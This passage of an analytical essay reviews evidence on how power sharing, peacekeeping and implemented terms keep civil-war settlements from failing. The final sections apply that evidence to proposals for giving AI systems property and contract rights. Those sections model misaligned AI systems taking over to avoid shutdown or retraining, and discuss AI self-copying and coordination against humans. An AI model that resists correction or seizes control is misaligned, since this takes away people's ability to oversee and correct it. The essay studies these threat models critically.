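That problem most affects the comparison between the two rows. An agreement counts as comprehensive when the parties have settled the substance of their dispute, and parties who can do that are probably more willing to stop fighting. The larger fall in violence after comprehensive agreements therefore doesn't show that mediators could get the same result by adding clauses to a weaker one.

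Comprehensive agreements contain more of every kind of provision. All of them mention the security forces, close to 90% mention human rights and equality, and over 80% include political power sharing. Close to 70% mention reform of the justice system, the subject on which they differ most from other agreements. Mueller and Rauh also found that comprehensive agreements tended to precede institutional changes associated with less violence, such as fairer courts and less exclusion from public services. This fits the idea that an agreement about political offices can lead to constraints on whoever holds them, but Mueller and Rauh followed agreements for at most 18 months, which is a short time to build a court system.

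### Whether victory brings a longer peace

Toft found in *Ending Civil Wars* that civil wars were more likely to restart after a negotiated settlement than after one side had won, and that peace lasted longest when the rebels won. The data cover 137 wars fought between 1940 and 2007 that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. Of the 113 wars that had ended by 2000, 79 ended in victory, 22 in a settlement, and 12 in a ceasefire or stalemate. In each decade before 1990, at least three-quarters of the wars that ended did so in victory. In the 1990s, 41% ended in victory and 41% in a settlement.

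Toft thinks settlements since the Cold War have offered the parties benefits for cooperating but too little threat of punishment for breaking the agreement. The strategist Edward Luttwak argued instead that outsiders should "give war a chance" by letting the two sides fight until one was beaten or both were exhausted. A common defence of that view is that a defeated army can't start another war. Toft replies that this doesn't explain why peace should last longest after rebel victories.

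Settlements are hard to compare with military victories mainly because the two sides can't simply choose which one they get. Governments and rebels often settle because neither can win, which leaves both able to fight again. This is a form of the selection bias that Wucherpfennig described in his early draft on ethnic conflicts. He found strong evidence that ignoring this bias makes power sharing look less effective than it is.

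There are also only 22 settlements, so one more failure would raise the failure rate by about 4.5 percentage points. Toft's threshold of 1,000 deaths a year excludes Northern Ireland, where the 1998 settlement has held. Settlements may well do better in smaller wars, but these data don't cover them.

Victory and power sharing can go together, since a winner can bring the losers into government. Sambanis (2020), in *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building*, reports Bumba Mukherjee's argument that power sharing works better after a victory than after a negotiated settlement. If that is right, part of the danger after a settlement comes from leaving two strong armies in place rather than from sharing power.

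Fighting on to victory may also kill more people than the longer peace would save. Suppose a war kills 5,000 people a year, and a second war would kill 25,000 in total. If the chance of a second war is 40% after a settlement and 15% after a victory, the victory saves 6,250 lives on average. The first war would kill that many people in 15 months, so fighting on would save lives only if victory came sooner than that, and generals' predictions of a quick victory are often wrong. This calculation leaves out what the winners might do to the losers.

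Toft's point about punishment still holds despite these objections. Power sharing alone may not preserve a settlement if neither side loses anything by breaking it, which is one reason researchers have studied outside guarantors.

### Whether former rebels in government fight again

Pospieszna and Schneider (2013), in *The Illusion of "Peace through Power-sharing"*, studied 601 cases in which fighting between a government and a rebel group had stopped between 1946 and 2009. They distinguished formal rules, such as proportional representation or federalism, from what the rebels' ethnic group actually obtained. They found no systematic effect of the rules on whether the same conflict restarted within five years.

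That is weak evidence against new power-sharing rules, because there were hardly any to study. Ninety per cent of the first parliamentary elections after a conflict used the pre-conflict electoral system, and only four countries had changed theirs. Most countries with proportional representation therefore had a system that had already failed to prevent one war. Pospieszna and Schneider also examined electoral rules only in democracies, which leaves out many countries where mediators recommend power sharing.

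According to the abstract of one study, bringing rebels into a government might increase the risk of another war. But in the study's results for wars over control of the government, conflicts were much less likely to restart if the rebels' group had gained a place in the central government, or a more senior one. The estimate is so large (a probit coefficient of −6.28) that probably none of the conflicts where the group had made such a gain restarted.

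But this is not strong evidence for power sharing. The analysis has only 65 cases, and few of them can have involved such a gain. Pospieszna and Schneider also looked for the gain during the same five years in which they checked whether the conflict restarted. A group that went back to war would probably have lost its ministers or never received any, so peace could have caused the inclusion rather than the other way round.

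More worryingly, they found that wars over territory seemed more likely to restart if the rebels' group had gained autonomy. The estimate (0.734, with a standard error of 0.444) was statistically significant only at the 10% level, and was no longer significant when they controlled for peace agreements instead of rebel victories. They also counted separatist control of territory as autonomy even if the government had never agreed to it, although a rebel army that holds a province by force is in a very different position from a regional government set up by treaty.

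Sambanis describes work with Nils-Christian Bormann and Mark Toukan suggesting that the effect of autonomy depends on which side foreigners supported in the last two years of a war. Autonomy was associated with a higher risk of another war where they had supported the rebels, and a lower risk where they had supported the government. A region that has its own government and a foreign ally can demand more, and its demands are harder to refuse.

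Governments can also cause a war by taking autonomy away. Sambanis and Micha Germann found that conflicts over self-determination were more likely to turn violent when a group had recently lost autonomy. Some of the wars that critics blame on autonomy may therefore have started because the government revoked it.

### Whether sharing power paralyses the state

Philip Roeder and Donald Rothchild have argued that power sharing can stop the fighting for a while but doesn't create a basis for lasting peace. *Power Sharing in Postconflict Societies* (Cammett and Malesky 2012) sets out their reasoning. If every group has a veto or a share of the executive, each can block all but the most harmless decisions, and leaders learn to threaten a breakdown to get their way. The government then provides poor services, and politics remains a contest between the groups that fought the war.

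Roeder and Rothchild prefer what they call power dividing, in which separate institutions check one another and no group controls any of them. Strøm and colleagues point out that this partly corresponds to what they call dispersive and constraining power sharing. The finding by Gates and colleagues about courts and liberties therefore supports some of what Roeder and Rothchild recommend, although Gates and colleagues call these arrangements power sharing and Roeder and Rothchild present them as an alternative to it.

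Cammett and Malesky accept much of the criticism of vetoes and shared executives but deny that it applies to every form of power sharing. In their study of negotiated settlements, countries that used closed-list proportional representation had better government and longer peace. Voters in this system choose a party's whole list rather than individual candidates, so parties can discipline their members and politicians have less reason to win personal support by handing out favours. Small groups can still win seats without any group holding a guaranteed veto.

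Cammett and Malesky illustrate the argument with Iraq, which switched from closed to open lists in November 2009. Before the election of March 2010, the authorities banned 511 candidates over alleged ties to Saddam Hussein's party, although many had already held important posts without trouble. Cammett and Malesky think that Shia leaders felt more threatened because individual names would appear on the ballot, but they acknowledge that so much else was happening in Iraq that nobody can be sure. The general finding is also open to doubt, because countries with stronger parties may be more likely to choose closed lists.

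Deadlock can also be much better than war. Northern Ireland's power-sharing government has stopped working for years at a time since 1998, and its public services have suffered, but the armed conflict has not resumed. The settlement has therefore succeeded by the standard used here, which is whether rebellion recurs, even though it has governed poorly.

Some arrangements reduce the risk of paralysis by being temporary or flexible. South Africa's transitional arrangement lasted from 1994 to 1999 and did not assign offices to racial groups. Nigeria has alternated key offices between regions. But under a temporary settlement, a group that expects to lose its protection has a reason to keep its weapons.

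### How far the findings depend on the definition

In *What Do We Know about Power Sharing after 50 Years?*, Farag, Jung and colleagues (2022) reviewed 373 articles published between 1969 and 2018. They classed 229 as reporting positive effects, 45 negative effects and 19 both. Another 78 reported no effects, though some may have covered only why countries adopt power sharing. Farag and colleagues conclude that power sharing generally has positive effects.

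A count like this is weak evidence on whether power sharing prevents wars. The effects counted include democracy and moderation between groups as well as peace. About 90% of the articles were studies of a single case or comparisons of a few, and 81 of them dealt with Northern Ireland, so one success can be counted many times. Only 99 articles included an empirical measure of power sharing. The most common definition, from the political scientist Arend Lijphart, has four parts: a grand coalition, a minority veto, proportional representation, and autonomy for each group. Farag and colleagues found no study that had measured exactly those four.

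Researchers who do measure power sharing disagree about which countries have had it. Sambanis compares several studies of what happened after civil wars.

| Study | Cases of power sharing or negotiated settlement |
|---|---|
| Fearon and Laitin (2008) | 9 |
| Hartzell and Hoddie (2003) | More than 30 |
| Mattes and Savun (2009) | 46 |
| Cammett and Malesky (2012) | 53 |

Different periods explain part of the gap, since Cammett and Malesky extended Hartzell and Hoddie's list to 2010. But Fearon and Laitin arrived at nine mainly because they coded wars by whether the rebels had got what they were fighting for, rather than whether the parties had signed a settlement. If five of those nine arrangements had failed, Fearon and Laitin would have concluded that power sharing usually fails, whereas five failures among 53 cases would be a failure rate of less than 10%.

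Researchers also have to decide whether to count power-sharing rules that nobody follows. The dataset that Gates and colleagues helped to build records rules formally in force, so Cyprus from 1975 to 2010 counts as a leading example of inclusive power sharing. Its 1960 constitution reserves a large part of the government for Turkish Cypriots, but they have lived under a separate administration since the island's partition in 1974. Bormann and colleagues found that formal rules affect ethnic conflict mostly by changing who actually holds power, so counting a rule that has no such effect is a serious mistake.

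Estimates of power sharing's effects also depend on which conflicts count as civil wars. Sambanis repeated an analysis of power sharing and democratic survival, changing only the list of civil wars and therefore which countries and years counted as post-conflict. The estimated effects changed greatly. With the new list, he also found considerable support for the view that regional autonomy makes another war less likely, the opposite of what Pospieszna and Schneider had concluded.

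## Why some settlements last

Settlements with similar terms can have very different results. The 1998 agreement in Northern Ireland and the 2015 agreement in South Sudan both put former enemies into a joint government. In Northern Ireland the peace has held for 28 years, although the joint government has repeatedly collapsed. In South Sudan, President Salva Kiir and his rival Riek Machar were at war again within eleven months. They signed a second agreement in 2018, but in March 2025 Kiir's government put Machar under house arrest, and it later charged him with treason and murder.

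Comparing the two places can't prove which condition mattered, because they differ so much in wealth, institutions and the scale of their wars. But it can show whether the conditions researchers propose work as expected.

### Outside guarantors

Walter argues that rebels need an outsider to protect them while they disarm. Her data on civil wars from 1940 to 1992 fit this theory well. About half of the wars had formal peace negotiations, and 62% of those negotiations produced a signed agreement. But the parties failed to carry out almost half of these agreements, so only about a third of negotiations led to a working settlement. Negotiations almost always succeeded if an outsider helped enforce or verify the agreement, and almost always failed otherwise.

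This pattern probably overstates what guarantors achieve, because outsiders may offer to help only when both sides seem serious about peace. It could instead understate their effect if peacekeepers go to the hardest cases. Fortna (2004), in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, tried to control for how difficult each case was. In data on civil conflicts from 1944 to 1997, peacekeepers reduced the risk of another war by more than 55%. For a country with a 10% yearly risk of renewed war, cutting that risk by 55% would lower the chance of war within five years from 41% to 21%.

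*The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (Walter, Howard and Fortna, 2020) reviews the many later studies and concludes that researchers should ask how, when and why peacekeeping works rather than whether it does. In the World Bank's *Most people think peacekeeping doesn’t work. They’re wrong*, Walter adds that missions do better when they are larger, have stronger mandates or are run by the UN. She blames failures such as Rwanda on governments that sent peacekeepers too late, sent too few, or didn't allow them to use force.

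Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2018), in *U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective. Here’s How We Tabulated This*, used a statistical model to simulate the years from 2001 to 2013 under different peacekeeping policies. They estimate that if the UN had stopped all peacekeeping in 2001, three or four more countries would have been in major conflict in 2013. If it had instead spent about $17 billion a year, roughly twice what it was spending when they wrote, it could have cut the number of major conflicts from six to two or three.

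The second estimate is much less certain. The six conflicts included Syria, Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan, where the UN Security Council was unlikely to agree on a large mission. The model assumes that peacekeepers would have done as well there as they did where the UN actually sent them. Campbell and Cunningham (2025) point out in *UN Peacekeeping is in Decline, What Does this Mean for Global Governance?* that the UN can deploy a mission only when the Council's five permanent members agree. Some of the success that researchers attribute to peacekeepers may therefore come from the great powers' support, and some may come from the mediators, election advisers and aid workers who operate alongside the troops.

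Peacekeepers can also keep the peace without bringing a settlement any closer. The UN has had a force in Cyprus since 1964, which did not prevent the island's partition in 1974. The force still had 735 soldiers at the end of 2025, and there was no settlement. *Peacekeeping*, an article in a Yale journal, dismisses the hope that peacekeeping helps enemies reach an agreement as mostly wishful thinking.

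Northern Ireland had no peacekeeping force, but outsiders helped verify disarmament. Martti Ahtisaari of Finland and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa inspected arms dumps of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in 2000 and 2001, and a small international commission led by a retired Canadian general confirmed in 2005 that the IRA had put its weapons beyond use. The British and Irish governments also bound themselves to the settlement by treaty. The case counts against the idea that a settlement needs foreign troops, but it fits Walter's broader claim, which includes outsiders who only verify.

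South Sudan has hosted one of the UN's largest peacekeeping missions since 2011, but war still broke out in 2013 and again in 2016. The peacekeepers sheltered tens of thousands of civilians in their bases but could not force Kiir and Machar to keep a bargain. The mission depends on the government's consent, so it is poorly placed to punish that government.

### When peacekeepers leave

The UN has not created a new peacekeeping operation since 2014. According to Campbell and Cunningham, its missions in Darfur and Mali left after the host governments withdrew their consent, although violence continued in both places. Peace operations of all kinds had 78,633 people at the end of 2025, 49% fewer than in 2016 and the fewest since at least 2000, according to *Developments and Trends in Multilateral Peace Operations, 2025* (Pfeifer Cruz and van der Lijn, 2026).

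A shortage of money caused much of the latest fall. Because major donors paid late or not at all, UN operations were $2 billion short in July 2025, more than 35% of a year's budget. The UN cut spending by 15% and the number of soldiers and police by about 25%.

Researchers know less about what happens after peacekeepers leave than about what they do while present. *In Search of Lost Peace* (Zeng 2025) used detailed maps of UN deployments and conflict in Africa. It found that peacekeepers made conflict less likely for a sustained period, but that deaths rose in the long run after a phased withdrawal. The withdrawals may not have caused the deaths, because violence can influence the decision to leave as well as result from it, as *Leaving on a High Note?* points out. The UN's 2025 cuts may eventually provide a better test, because they resulted from a shortage of money rather than from events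 in each country.

A group may also refuse to settle if the guarantee behind the settlement may soon expire. In the worked version of Wucherpfennig's game, the group accepts a share of 0.35 only if it expects to keep at least 71% of it. Suppose the group expects to keep 80% if peacekeepers stay and 40% if they leave early. If it thinks both outcomes are equally likely, it expects to keep 60%, so it refuses the offer. Cuts to peacekeeping missions elsewhere could therefore make new settlements harder to reach, even in countries that have never had peacekeepers.

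The UN mission in South Sudan still had 12,232 people at the end of 2025, making it the second-largest peace operation in the world. But United Nations University's *Defaulting transition* reports that a funding crisis has forced the mission to pull back without a transition plan, while the country appears to be on the verge of civil war. The regional body that monitors South Sudan's ceasefire is also short of money.

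### Carrying out the terms

Signing an agreement is easier than carrying it out, and some terms are much harder to carry out than others. Jarstad and Nilsson (2008), in *From Words to Deeds*, argue that the hard ones matter most, because a party that carries them out despite the difficulty signals good faith.

Suppose rebels think a government is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. A sincere government would give them cabinet posts 90% of the time, and an insincere one would do so 70% of the time because it can easily dismiss them later. Receiving the posts would raise the rebels' confidence that the government is sincere from 50% to only 56%. Merging the two armies is riskier, so suppose a sincere government would do it 70% of the time and an insincere one only 10%. A merger would raise the rebels' confidence from 50% to 88%.

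Jarstad and Nilsson studied peace agreements signed between 1989 and 2004 and recorded when the parties fully carried out three kinds of pact: political pacts on central government, military pacts on integrating the armed forces, and territorial pacts on decentralisation. Peace was more likely to last once the parties had carried out a military or territorial pact. Carrying out a political pact had no statistically significant effect, though the estimate was in the direction of longer peace.

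Governments also kept less demanding promises more often. Bormann and colleagues report that, in the study, governments kept about 75% of political pacts, 55% of territorial ones and 34.5% of military ones.

The estimated effects of military and territorial pacts are very large, with hazard ratios of practically zero, probably because no agreement broke down after the parties had fully carried out either kind of pact. But there were few such cases. Of the 83 agreements, 70 provided for some power sharing. Nine of those contained only a military pact and 24 contained more than one kind of pact, so at most 33 included a military pact. The parties fully carried out only about 11 military pacts, and one or two failures among them would have made the result much weaker.

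In *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, Hoddie and Hartzell (2003) reached a similar conclusion from 16 agreements between 1980 and 1996. The two studies cover overlapping periods, so some settlements may appear in both.

It is also hard to tell whether carrying out the terms causes peace. Enemies who already trust each other will find it easier to merge their armies, and a deal that is falling apart will prevent a merger. Jarstad and Nilsson partly guard against this by using the previous year's progress to predict whether peace fails. This ensures that the progress came before the outcome, but it doesn't remove the effect of trust.

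The same study found no direct effect of peacekeeping forces on whether peace lasted. This may not be evidence against guarantors. If peacekeepers help mainly by making it safe to merge armies, controlling for whether the parties merged them would hide much of the peacekeepers' effect.

Northern Ireland fits Jarstad and Nilsson's argument well. Its joint government did not function from 2002 to 2007, from 2017 to 2020, or from 2022 to 2024. But the British government released paramilitary prisoners, replaced the police force and withdrew most of its soldiers, and the IRA disarmed. In South Sudan, Kiir and Machar formed a joint cabinet in 2020 but made little progress on the single army they had promised, so the country still had two armies.

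### Who the deal leaves out

Even if everyone who signs a settlement keeps it, people outside it can go on fighting. In 2005 Sudan's government made peace with its main southern rebels and escalated its war in Darfur. In the Philippines, the government signed an agreement with the Moro National Liberation Front in 1996, but the rival Moro Islamic Liberation Front grew stronger.

Ottmann (2020), in *Peace for our time?*, studied this kind of violence after 65 agreements in Africa and Asia between 1989 and 2006. He followed each for up to five years, or until the signatories returned to war with each other. They did so in 32 cases, almost three-quarters of them within the first year.

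Ottmann distinguishes personalised power sharing, which gives ministries to rebel leaders, from structural power sharing, which covers regional autonomy, reserved seats in parliament and proportional representation. He argues that leaders can use money from their ministries to pay their fighters, reward supporters and suppress rivals. Structural power sharing spreads resources more widely, so the signatories have less to spend and excluded leaders find it easier to organise. The table gives his predictions for fighting between signatories and groups outside the deal.

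| Arrangement in place | Predicted battle deaths a month |
|---|---|
| No ministries held by rebels | 27 |
| Two ministries | 19 |
| Six ministries | 10 |
| No structural arrangements | 13 |
| One structural arrangement | 30 |
| Two | 76 |
| Three | 207 |

The figures for two and three structural arrangements come from only 127 of the 2,319 months in the data and are very uncertain. The direction of the results is more reliable. Ottmann also compared different months after the same agreement, so fixed differences between countries can't explain the results. In this comparison, each extra ministry was followed by about 9% fewer deaths, and each structural arrangement by about 54% more. But conditions also change within a country. A government might grant autonomy because a new rebellion has begun, in which case the fighting would have caused the autonomy.

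Jarstad and Nilsson found that carrying out a territorial pact kept the peace between those who signed it. Ottmann finds more fighting with groups that didn't sign, which, if right, means the same provision can also make violence worse. Ottmann's finding is plausible in the Philippines, where the autonomous region's weak powers left the Moro National Liberation Front unable to control its own territory.

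Fewer deaths don't necessarily mean that groups left out of a settlement are satisfied, because the signatories may have become better at suppressing them. Keeping the peace by handing out ministries also requires money. Ottmann cites Alex de Waal's research on South Sudan, whose leaders held down ethnic tensions within their army by distributing money widely. De Waal links the war of 2013 to the collapse of that system when the money ran out.

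A government could instead include every group, but a larger coalition has more members who might turn on each other. Bormann and colleagues estimate the effect of moving from no formal rules for inclusive government to all the ones they measured. By changing who holds office, the rules would raise the yearly probability of war between coalition partners by 0.023 percentage points and lower the probability of war with excluded groups by 0.017 points. These changes roughly cancel out, and each amounts to only one war in every 4,000 to 6,000 country-years.

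Bormann and colleagues also tested the reverse order, in which sharing power in practice leads to formal power-sharing rules. The effect of sharing power in practice on conflict did not depend on the rules. If a government already shares power, writing the arrangement into its constitution may therefore do little more to prevent conflict.

In South Sudan, the National Salvation Front refused to sign the 2018 agreement and kept fighting. Northern Ireland's settlement had violent opponents too. In August 1998 a splinter group, the Real IRA, killed 29 people with a bomb in Omagh. But most republicans stayed with Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, which soon had ministers in the government. The settlement also left room for opponents to change their minds. The Democratic Unionist Party campaigned against the agreement in 1998, but it took the ministries it was entitled to and agreed in 2007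 to lead a government with Sinn Féin.

### Provisions that reduce fear or raise the cost of war

Mattes and Savun argue that settlements are more likely to last when their provisions reduce fear or make fighting harder. Guaranteed posts reduce fear because they limit what one side can do to the other. A buffer zone between two armies makes fighting harder because neither can easily launch a surprise attack. Mattes and Savun found that peace lasted longer after settlements with more of these provisions, though enemies who agreed to more of them may already have been readier for peace.

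In Wucherpfennig's game, reducing fear raises the credibility of the government's promise (Ω), and a buffer zone raises the cost of war. In the worked example, the group refuses an offer of 0.35 if it expects to keep only 60% of it, because the offer is then worth 0.21 and fighting is worth 0.25. If a veto over changes to the agreement raised Ω from 0.60 to 0.75, the offer would be worth about 0.26 and the group would accept. If a buffer zone instead raised the group's cost of war from 0.15 to 0.20, fighting would be worth 0.20, and the group would accept the original offer even if it still expected to keep only 60% of it.

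A provision that makes a return to war worse for only one side could do harm. If rebels hand in their weapons while the army stays in its barracks nearby, war becomes worse for the rebels and easier for the government, which then has more reason to break its word. Northern Ireland avoided some of this danger because disarmament took seven years and the British Army reduced its presence over the same period.

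Parties often sign several agreements, and a new one doesn't necessarily mean the last one failed. Jarstad and Nilsson treat a second agreement between the same parties as a replacement if the parties haven't returned to violence in between, as with the agreements in Djibouti in 2000 and 2001. In 2006, Northern Ireland's parties and the British and Irish governments negotiated to restore the joint government, and they settled the status of the police as part of that effort. South Sudan's 2018 agreement, by contrast, came after two more years of war. It again made Machar first vice president under Kiir, an arrangement that had already broken down in 2013 and 2016.

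### When shares no longer match strength

A settlement can also fail because the balance of strength changes while the terms stay the same. The table shows how Fearon's bargaining range moves as the group grows stronger while its share stays fixed at 0.35. It uses the same costs as before (0.15 for the group and 0.20 for the government) and assumes both sides trust the agreement completely.

| Group's chance of winning | Shares that both sides prefer to war | What happens to a share of 0.35 |
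|---|---|---|
| 10% | Up to 0.30 | The government would rather fight than keep paying it |
| 20% | 0.05 to 0.40 | It holds |
| 40% | 0.25 to 0.60 | It holds |
| 60% | 0.45 to 0.80 | The group would rather fight than accept it |

The agreement survives as long as the group's chance of winning a war stays between 15% and 50%. Outside that range, one side has a reason to demand new terms or go to war. If war did more harm to both sides, the agreement could survive larger changes in that chance, which is another argument for provisions that make fighting more harmful. The parties could also renegotiate peacefully, but only if the side that would gain from new terms can be trusted not to demand more later.

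A deal may not match the parties' strength even when they sign it. Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen, cited by Jarstad and Nilsson, suggest that agreements imposed by outsiders can be fragile for this reason. Kiir signed the 2015 agreement under threat of sanctions and attached a list of reservations, so he may have accepted a larger share for Machar than he thought Machar could win by fighting.

The 2018 agreement gave Kiir's side 20 of 35 ministries and Machar's side nine. Elections would have changed those shares, but the parties kept postponing them, and in 2024 they moved the vote to December 2026. Meanwhile, several of Machar's commanders defected, so his army weakened while his share of ministries stayed the same. In the model, a government is most tempted to take back concessions in this situation. Machar's arrest in 2025 fits that explanation, though Kiir may also have been worried about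 his own succession.

In Northern Ireland, by contrast, parties receive ministries in proportion to their seats in the assembly, so their shares change after each election. When Sinn Féin became the largest party in 2022, it gained the right to nominate the first minister. The Democratic Unionists refused to join a government for almost two years, mainly over post-Brexit trade rules, but returned as the second party in February 2024. The formula allocates power by votes rather than military strength, so it can keep the peace only where parties no longer expect to gain more by fighting than by winning elections.

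## What the evidence implies for rights-based bargains with AI systems

Some scholars want to offer AI systems the kind of bargain that governments offer to groups that might revolt. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving them private-law rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Corporations already have these rights. The proposal concerns future systems that are roughly as capable as people and "misaligned", meaning they pursue goals people don't want. Its purpose is to protect humans, so it doesn't depend on whether such systems are conscious.

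### Why trade might prevent a revolt

Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company gains by replacing a misaligned system with one closer to what the company wants, and the replaced system can't achieve its goal. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Humans could attack by shutting down or retraining the AI, and the AI could attack by taking over.

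If both sides leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace.

Threats of punishment don't help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose humans respect this right but still make the AI work for them, so that the AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI then does better to obey than to fight for 1,000. But if a lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to divide. The AI would need more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, so no split would satisfy both.

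Trade creates value instead of dividing a fixed amount. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. In the model, every trade gives each side a payoff of 3, and they can then trade again. An attack ends the game and leaves the attacker with 5,000 in total. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 from trade, which makes trading the better choice.

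Such a bargain requires humans to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein argue that even a system that is better than people at every task could gain by hiring them. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 for a tax return that she could do herself in half an hour, because she can bill $500 in that time. An AI that is short of computer chips could similarly pay people to do work that would otherwise tie up its chips. If it were short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to take their energy than to hire them.

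### Discounting and trust

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than immediate ones. They write that including it would generally only increase the number of rounds before trade becomes the better choice. That is true only if the players discount the future very little.

Let δ be the value today of a gain of 1 in the next round. An endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which equals 5,000 when δ is 0.9994. If δ is any lower, trading forever is worth less than attacking. The last column of the table assumes that each side chooses once between attacking and trading forever.

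| Discount factor (δ) | Value of endless trade | Rounds until trade overtakes attack | How sure each side must be that the other will trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9990 | 3,000 | Never | No level is enough |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 | Never | No level is enough |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 | 50% |
| 0.9997 | 10,000 | 2,311 | 17% |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 1,824 | 4% |

How much patience this requires depends on the length of a round. If the two sides trade every day, a δ of 0.9994 means discounting the future by about 20% a year, and most people are more patient than that. If they trade once a year, it means discounting by only 0.06% a year. More generally, the gain from each round must exceed 1 − δ times what an attack would bring. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a year's trade must be worth more than a tenth of everything the attacker could seize. An economy with very capable AI might meet that condition,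 so discounting doesn't refute the proposal, but repetition alone can't make peace more profitable than attack.

The discount factor (δ) also has to account for the risk that the arrangement ends. If an AI expects a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its rights in each round, its δ can be at most 0.999, which is low enough that it should attack in this game.

The rule that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total also matters, because a late attacker gives up everything it earned before. If it could keep those earnings, only the value of future trade would deter an attack, and 1,667 rounds of past trade would make no difference.

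Even when trade is worth more than attacking, mutual attack remains an equilibrium. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trading. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and compare the game to a stag hunt, in which hunters catch the stag only if they all cooperate. They think the larger rewards make trade the natural choice. But when trade is worth only 5,001, a side should trade only if it is 99.9% sure that the other will too. A side that thinks the other is equally likely to trade or attack should trade only if trade is worth more than 6,000. Contract rights can make trade worthwhile for sides that trust each other, but the sides still need a reason for that trust. Salib and Goldstein hope the law itself would provide one by showing that humans intend to cooperate.

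### The human evidence for peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein cite three kinds of evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade between states to peace as studies finding the opposite.

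None of this evidence measures what happens when a government gives rights to a group that might rebel. The Indian finding concerns commerce between communities, and states can trade without being granted a right to. The experiment gave Israeli voters a financial stake, and they resemble the humans who would grant rights more than the AI systems that would receive them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people with a stake in peace would keep a bargain than that a potential rebel would.

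Salib and Goldstein also write that countries that respect the economic rights of marginalised minorities tend to have less domestic strife. That pattern would be much more relevant to bargains with AI systems, but the only study they cite for it is the Israeli experiment, which by their description did not compare countries or measure minority rights.

### Owners who defend the property system

Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AI systems with property would have a reason to protect everyone's property, even if human labour had become worthless. For comparison, the other 49 American states could change the constitution, seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth and win any war that followed. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that other owners would fear being next, and people would stop working and investing. If AI systems seized human property,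 each of them would also fear being next.

Suppose an AI owns property worth 100 and could gain 20 by helping to seize what humans own. It should refuse if helping would raise its risk of later losing everything by more than about 17 percentage points (20 divided by 120). An AI that owns 10 and could gain 100 should refuse only if its risk would rise by more than about 91 points (100 divided by 110). Assadi's mechanism is therefore weakest at the beginning, when humans own nearly everything, although AI systems may also be least able to seize human property then.

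Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI quickly becomes stronger than everyone else, since it would have no other owners to worry about. In January 2026 Assadi put the chance of a sudden, software-driven leap in AI capabilities at 5–10%. The argument also fails if AI systems can coordinate so well that they no longer need property rules.

AI systems might also agree to respect one another's property but not that of humans. Assadi replies that denying AI systems rights would make this division more likely, and points to slave revolts such as Haiti's, after which the new ruler ordered the killing of the French in 1804. But another of Assadi's examples suggests that owners can feel secure while a separate group loses its property. The Cherokees made treaties with the United States and took up the kind of farming its government encouraged, yet Andrew Jackson's administration took their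 land. Assadi argues that this hurt the United States because other tribes then found its offers harder to believe, but the settlers' own property system survived.

Assadi also expects rights to improve AI systems' goals, which Salib and Goldstein take as fixed. If an AI could keep its wages, a company would recover its costs only by building an AI that wanted to repay them. Companies might instead avoid building systems that qualify for rights. AXRP's podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) covers whether companies could profitably make such systems and whether reputation could serve the same purpose as rights.

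### Whether a stake and a promise would be enough

Salib and Goldstein take some of their theory from Fearon and Robert Powell, but neither they nor Assadi tests their proposals against the research on concessions, ethnic inclusion and peace settlements. Applying that research to AI is therefore a new inference, and it can show only which parts of the bargain have worked among people.

AI systems differ from human groups in ways that could make the bargain easier or harder. Developers can retrain an AI's goals and may be able to inspect its internal workings, while no government can do this to a rebel movement. An AI may feel no anger, so past mistreatment might matter less. But it can copy itself, which makes it unclear who holds a right and could turn one party to a deal into millions. Its abilities may also grow much faster than an ethnic group's population or army. For these reasons,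 Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems rights to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their activities private.

The proposal first requires that a stake in the existing order makes revolt less attractive. Ethnic groups excluded from government started conflicts about twice as often as those that shared power. But a share of government is much more than a right to own property, and the evidence on purely material benefits is mixed. Cash payments temporarily reduced violence in the Philippines but did not reduce it in Niger.

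Salib and Goldstein expect rights to matter only for AI systems of moderate power, since humans could control weaker ones anyway and much stronger ones would have little to fear from a war. Wucherpfennig's game also has a middle range of groups that an offer can keep peaceful. It is hard to recognise when an AI system enters that range. Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late, partly because they expect people to override those rights if AI systems did something frightening.

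The evidence on ethnic groups suggests that granting AI systems rights and then withdrawing them could be worse than never granting them, since groups that had recently lost power had about five times the odds of starting a conflict. A law-abiding AI would also risk losing its rights because of what another AI did.

That makes the promise harder to believe and, in Wucherpfennig's terms, lowers Ω, the share of the offer that the AI expects to keep. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans would keep their word because they would lose the gains from trade if they broke it. They add that granting rights early would show good faith, since humans would be giving up profits they could have taken by force.

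But a signal is convincing only if someone insincere would be unlikely to send it. A government that planned to revoke AI systems' rights later could easily grant them while the systems were still weak, just as an insincere government could give cabinet posts to former rebels. Merging the two sides' armies is a more convincing signal. The equivalent with AI systems would be to give up some means of controlling them, which is what people worried about a takeover least want to do.

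The model also treats humanity as a single player, but one country's promise wouldn't bind another, just as Uganda's offer of amnesty to Joseph Kony didn't bind the International Criminal Court.

### Courts without votes

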